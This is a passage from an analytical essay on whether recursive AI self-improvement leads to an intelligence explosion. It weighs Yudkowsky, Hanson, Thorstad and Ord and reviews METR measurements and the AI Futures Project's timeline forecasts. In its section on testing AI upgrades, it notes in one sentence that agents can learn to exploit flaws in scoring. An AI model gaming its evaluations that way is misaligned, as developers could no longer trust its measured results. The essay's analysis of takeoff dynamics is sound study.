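Yudkowsky argued instead that a process that is good at improving other things will either stall or explode when people apply it to itself. The chance of anything resembling human-scale progress is "unbelievably low", according to a summary of his essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*. He reasoned that natural selection had improved brains steadily, without slowing down, and that human brains had then produced accelerating technology while staying roughly the same themselves. If technology could also improve the minds that produce it, the returns would have to shrink at exactly the right rate for progress to stay moderate.

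The part about evolution is questionable. Only intelligent beings can ask how hard intelligence was to evolve, so they will always find that it evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was. Even if brains improved steadily under natural selection, that wouldn't show how hard it is for a mind to improve its own design.

### The gradual acceleration since then

AI now helps to develop AI, and so far progress has neither stalled nor exploded. METR measures the length of the software tasks that models can complete half the time, where length means how long a task takes a person. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that this length had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. It would grow about 3.3-fold in a year at the historical rate and about 6.5-fold at the 2025 rate.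 Greenblatt had thought progress in 2025 might be much faster, and noted that there had been no very large jumps.

Much of that acceleration probably came from reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure feedback directly. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic in 2026 is better evidence, and it implies that AI made progress there perhaps 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. That is a large effect, but it is still the human-scale progress that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely.

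Yudkowsky can reasonably reply that his claim was about a system that improves itself, and that he expected people to do most of the work until the system was good enough to take over. People at AI companies still set the goals and judge the results, so that hasn't happened yet. But then his claim predicts very little about the period before the system takes over, which is the only period anyone has observed. If the human share of the work shrinks gradually, progress should speed up gradually too. A smooth start could still be followed by an intelligence explosion, but it gives companies and governments more warning than the 2008 essays suggested.

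Hanson objected at the time that several things can promote one another's growth without that growth accelerating, and that Yudkowsky's model left out factors that even simple economic models include. Developments since then have supported his objection. An AI company needs chips, electricity, data and time to run experiments, and a better model doesn't automatically provide more of any of them.

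### Minds as cities

Hanson also doubts that anyone could redesign a mind all at once. In *Is The City-ularity Near?*, he compares minds with cities. A planner starting from scratch might draw a much better street plan than New York's, but a city works because many details fit together, and nobody knows enough to redesign them all. Hanson thinks minds, like cities, improve gradually.

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson describing the scenario he mainly argues against. In it, a small team with few resources finds one big innovation in AI architecture, and its system quickly becomes far more capable than everything else. The history of AI mostly supports Hanson. Leading models have come from large companies that combined many improvements, and AIDE² made its progress through several modest rewrites.

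But a developer who wants to change a network's layout can train a new one, while a city planner has to persuade millions of people to move. The transformer replaced an older design almost completely within a few years, and it accounts for most of the gains in training efficiency since 2012 that researchers have been able to explain. Hanson can accept a few unusually large innovations like this, since he claims only that most progress comes from small ones.

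Gradual improvement can also be fast. A thousand gains of 1% multiply to a factor of about 21,000, and software agents might find those gains much faster than people could. Hanson's comparison is a good reason to doubt that one insight will transform AI overnight, but it gives little evidence of how fast many small insights could add up.

### Whether harder problems cancel out better researchers

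Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion needs extraordinary growth that lasts through many doublings, and he thinks neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has given enough evidence to expect it. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20. As a warning, he mentions a 1960 model that fitted the growth of the world's population very well and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and its growth has slowed.

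His main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 new drugs, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of computer chip research fell by a factor of 18, and chips kept improving at a steady pace only because companies spent much more on research.

The figure for chips is less discouraging than it seems. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years. Spread over about 21 doublings, the 18-fold fall means that each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, each doubling would have provided up to 100% more research. Drug research doesn't get this benefit, because a new heart medicine doesn't increase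 the capacity to do more research.

Whether progress speeds up therefore depends on which effect is larger. Economists' models of AI research often express this as

growth rate of *A* ∝ A^(λ − β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI researchers, who run on a fixed stock of computers. A higher λ means extra researchers add more, and a higher β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers produces only 50% more research, because they duplicate one another's work. If each doubling of efficiency makes further progress 14% harder, the growth rate multiplies by 1.5/1.14, or about 1.3, with each doubling of efficiency, so growth accelerates. If it makes further progress 60% harder, the growth rate falls by about 6% each time.

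Nobody has reliably measured either effect for AI research. Thorstad is right that the proportionality thesis lacks strong support, and it would be unreasonable to assume the thesis is true, since most fields of research have slowed down in this way. But his examples don't show that it is false for researchers who are themselves the product of the research.

### The length of each cycle

Equations like Yudkowsky's treat improvement as continuous, but someone has to design, build and test each new system before it can help with the next. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that if each of these cycles takes at least some minimum time, capability can't become infinite in a finite time. Only a finite number of cycles can fit into that time, and each adds a finite amount, however large.

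Growth without limit in a finite time therefore requires the cycles to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first takes 12 months and each one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into 24 months. If each cycle instead takes 12 months divided by its number (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the cycles also shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit. The first thousand would take about seven and a half years. When the cycles shrink quickly enough, the same gain from each one is enough for growth without limit.

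Ord thinks real cycles are very unlikely to get arbitrarily short. A new scaffold can take seconds, better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's chips could take decades. The shortest cycles improve only a small part of the system, so their gains probably run out soon unless something else changes too. This fits the experiments with frozen models, in which agents that rewrote their own scaffolds made rapid progress at first and then much less.

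This result rules out reaching infinity, but progress could still be fast. Suppose a system has a capability of 2 on some scale and squares it every six months. After three years it has reached 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, without the cycles getting any shorter. Ord also notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress, which could be dangerous even without an explosion.

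He thinks it plausible that growth would pass through several phases. While people do the research, capability would grow exponentially. As AI takes over the research, each cycle would get shorter and growth would speed up. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again, but at a much faster rate, until capability approaches some limit. This path falls in the middle ground that Yudkowsky thought was narrow.

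Ord also warns that nobody can identify an explosion from a short stretch of data. Capability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate could keep rising like that forever, without capability becoming infinite at any date. Many people who saw those first three months would conclude that it was heading for infinity. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report how long their cycles take.

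### What the human record implies for machines

Humans have never started a chain of upgrades, so their history can't show whether one would speed up or run out. Hanson suggested that rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually produce very high intelligence even without deliberate upgrades. Chalmers replied that three points per decade would add only 90 points in 300 years, far short of the gap between humans and mice. Even 90 points would overstate the gain if, as is likely, the rise in scores doesn't reflect a rise in general ability.

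The usual argument that machines will succeed where humans haven't is based on differences between software and brains. The first is that software is readable. A developer can print every weight in a model, while nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a human brain. But researchers can explain only fragments of what a large model's weights do. When Qwen models edited their own weights, the largest made a modest improvement and a smaller one reduced its accuracy to zero. The code that trains a model is much easier to understand, because people or AI agents wrote it step by step. Most improvements will therefore probably come from changing the training rather than editing the finished weights.

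Software is also easy to copy, so an improvement can spread very quickly. Training a scientist takes more than 20 years, and their knowledge dies with them, but a company can start thousands of copies of a model within hours. However, the copies need chips to run on. They also tend to make the same mistakes, as the 30 agents from one model family did, so they may all get stuck at the same place when they look for the next improvement.

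Upgrades to AI are also easier to test than upgrades to people. A developer can give two versions of a model the same thousand problems from the same starting point, which is impossible with people. A trial of gene editing for intelligence would have to follow children for years. But testing AI is expensive, especially when the gains are small, and agents can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. The hardest thing to test is whether a change that helps a small model will still help a very large one, and this matters most for building the next generation.

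If a change to an AI model turns out badly, the developer can go back to the old weights, whereas nobody can undo a bad edit in every cell of a child's body. This lets AI companies take risks that would be unacceptable with people. But going back helps only if somebody notices the problem, and some flaws may appear only in situations nobody tested. It also can't undo what the faulty model did while it was running, or recover copies that others have downloaded.

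The largest difference between embryo selection and AI may be how long each upgrade takes. With a gain of 5 IQ points per generation, embryo selection would need three generations, or about 75 years, to raise the average by 15 points. AI companies release new models every few months, but the next model may depend on data centres, power stations and chip factories that take years to build, and their construction is hard to speed up.

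Together, these differences make it much easier to start a chain of upgrades in software than in brains. They are weaker evidence that the chain would continue. Quick, cheap and reversible tests are very valuable while good ideas remain, but they don't determine how many good ideas there are.

### What current forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later revised that figure to about 75%. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo gave even odds that by mid-2028 a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. His previous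 date was late 2029.

The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean roughly that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance had been less than 4%. Their main evidence was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they derived the 1.7-fold speedup.

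The forecast for 2027 depends less on the proportionality thesis than one might expect. One of its estimates extends in a straight line the recent rise in AI's "research taste", or judgement about which experiments are worth running, and reaches the milestone by the end of 2027. Another extends the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated and gets a similar date. A third extends researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them and gets mid-2028. None of these relies on automation speeding progress up any further. They rely only on Chalmers's extension premise, that the methods that have worked so far will keep working for another year or two.

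The group's fuller model includes feedback from automation. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the versions that matched a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. They also cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can sustain an explosion. Because the model assumes this condition, it can estimate how fast an explosion would be, but not whether one will happen.

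Progress after the milestone depends much more on the amplification premise. If better AI researchers find improvements faster than improvements get harder to find, superintelligence could follow soon. If they don't, a company could replace its whole research staff with AI and still see progress slow. The cycle times that Ord emphasises also matter more at that stage, because human working hours would no longer be the main delay.

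The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development down. Lifland and colleagues want companies to slow down, because they don't think anyone is on track to make such a system safe. A deliberate slowdown would make the forecast wrong, and it is the obstacle Chalmers considered most likely.

Even the near-term dates depend on how one extends a short record. One version of the fuller model assumes that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, before the 1.7 in November. If the factor kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 2.7 by November 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) instead extrapolates AI's effect on coding by assuming that the part of the speedup above 1 doubles at a steady rate. If the overall speedup followed the same rule, that part would have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, and the factor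 would reach about 9.6 by November 2027. Two estimates can't show which curve is right, and METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total speedup, including causes other than AI, were anywhere between 1.3 and 3.
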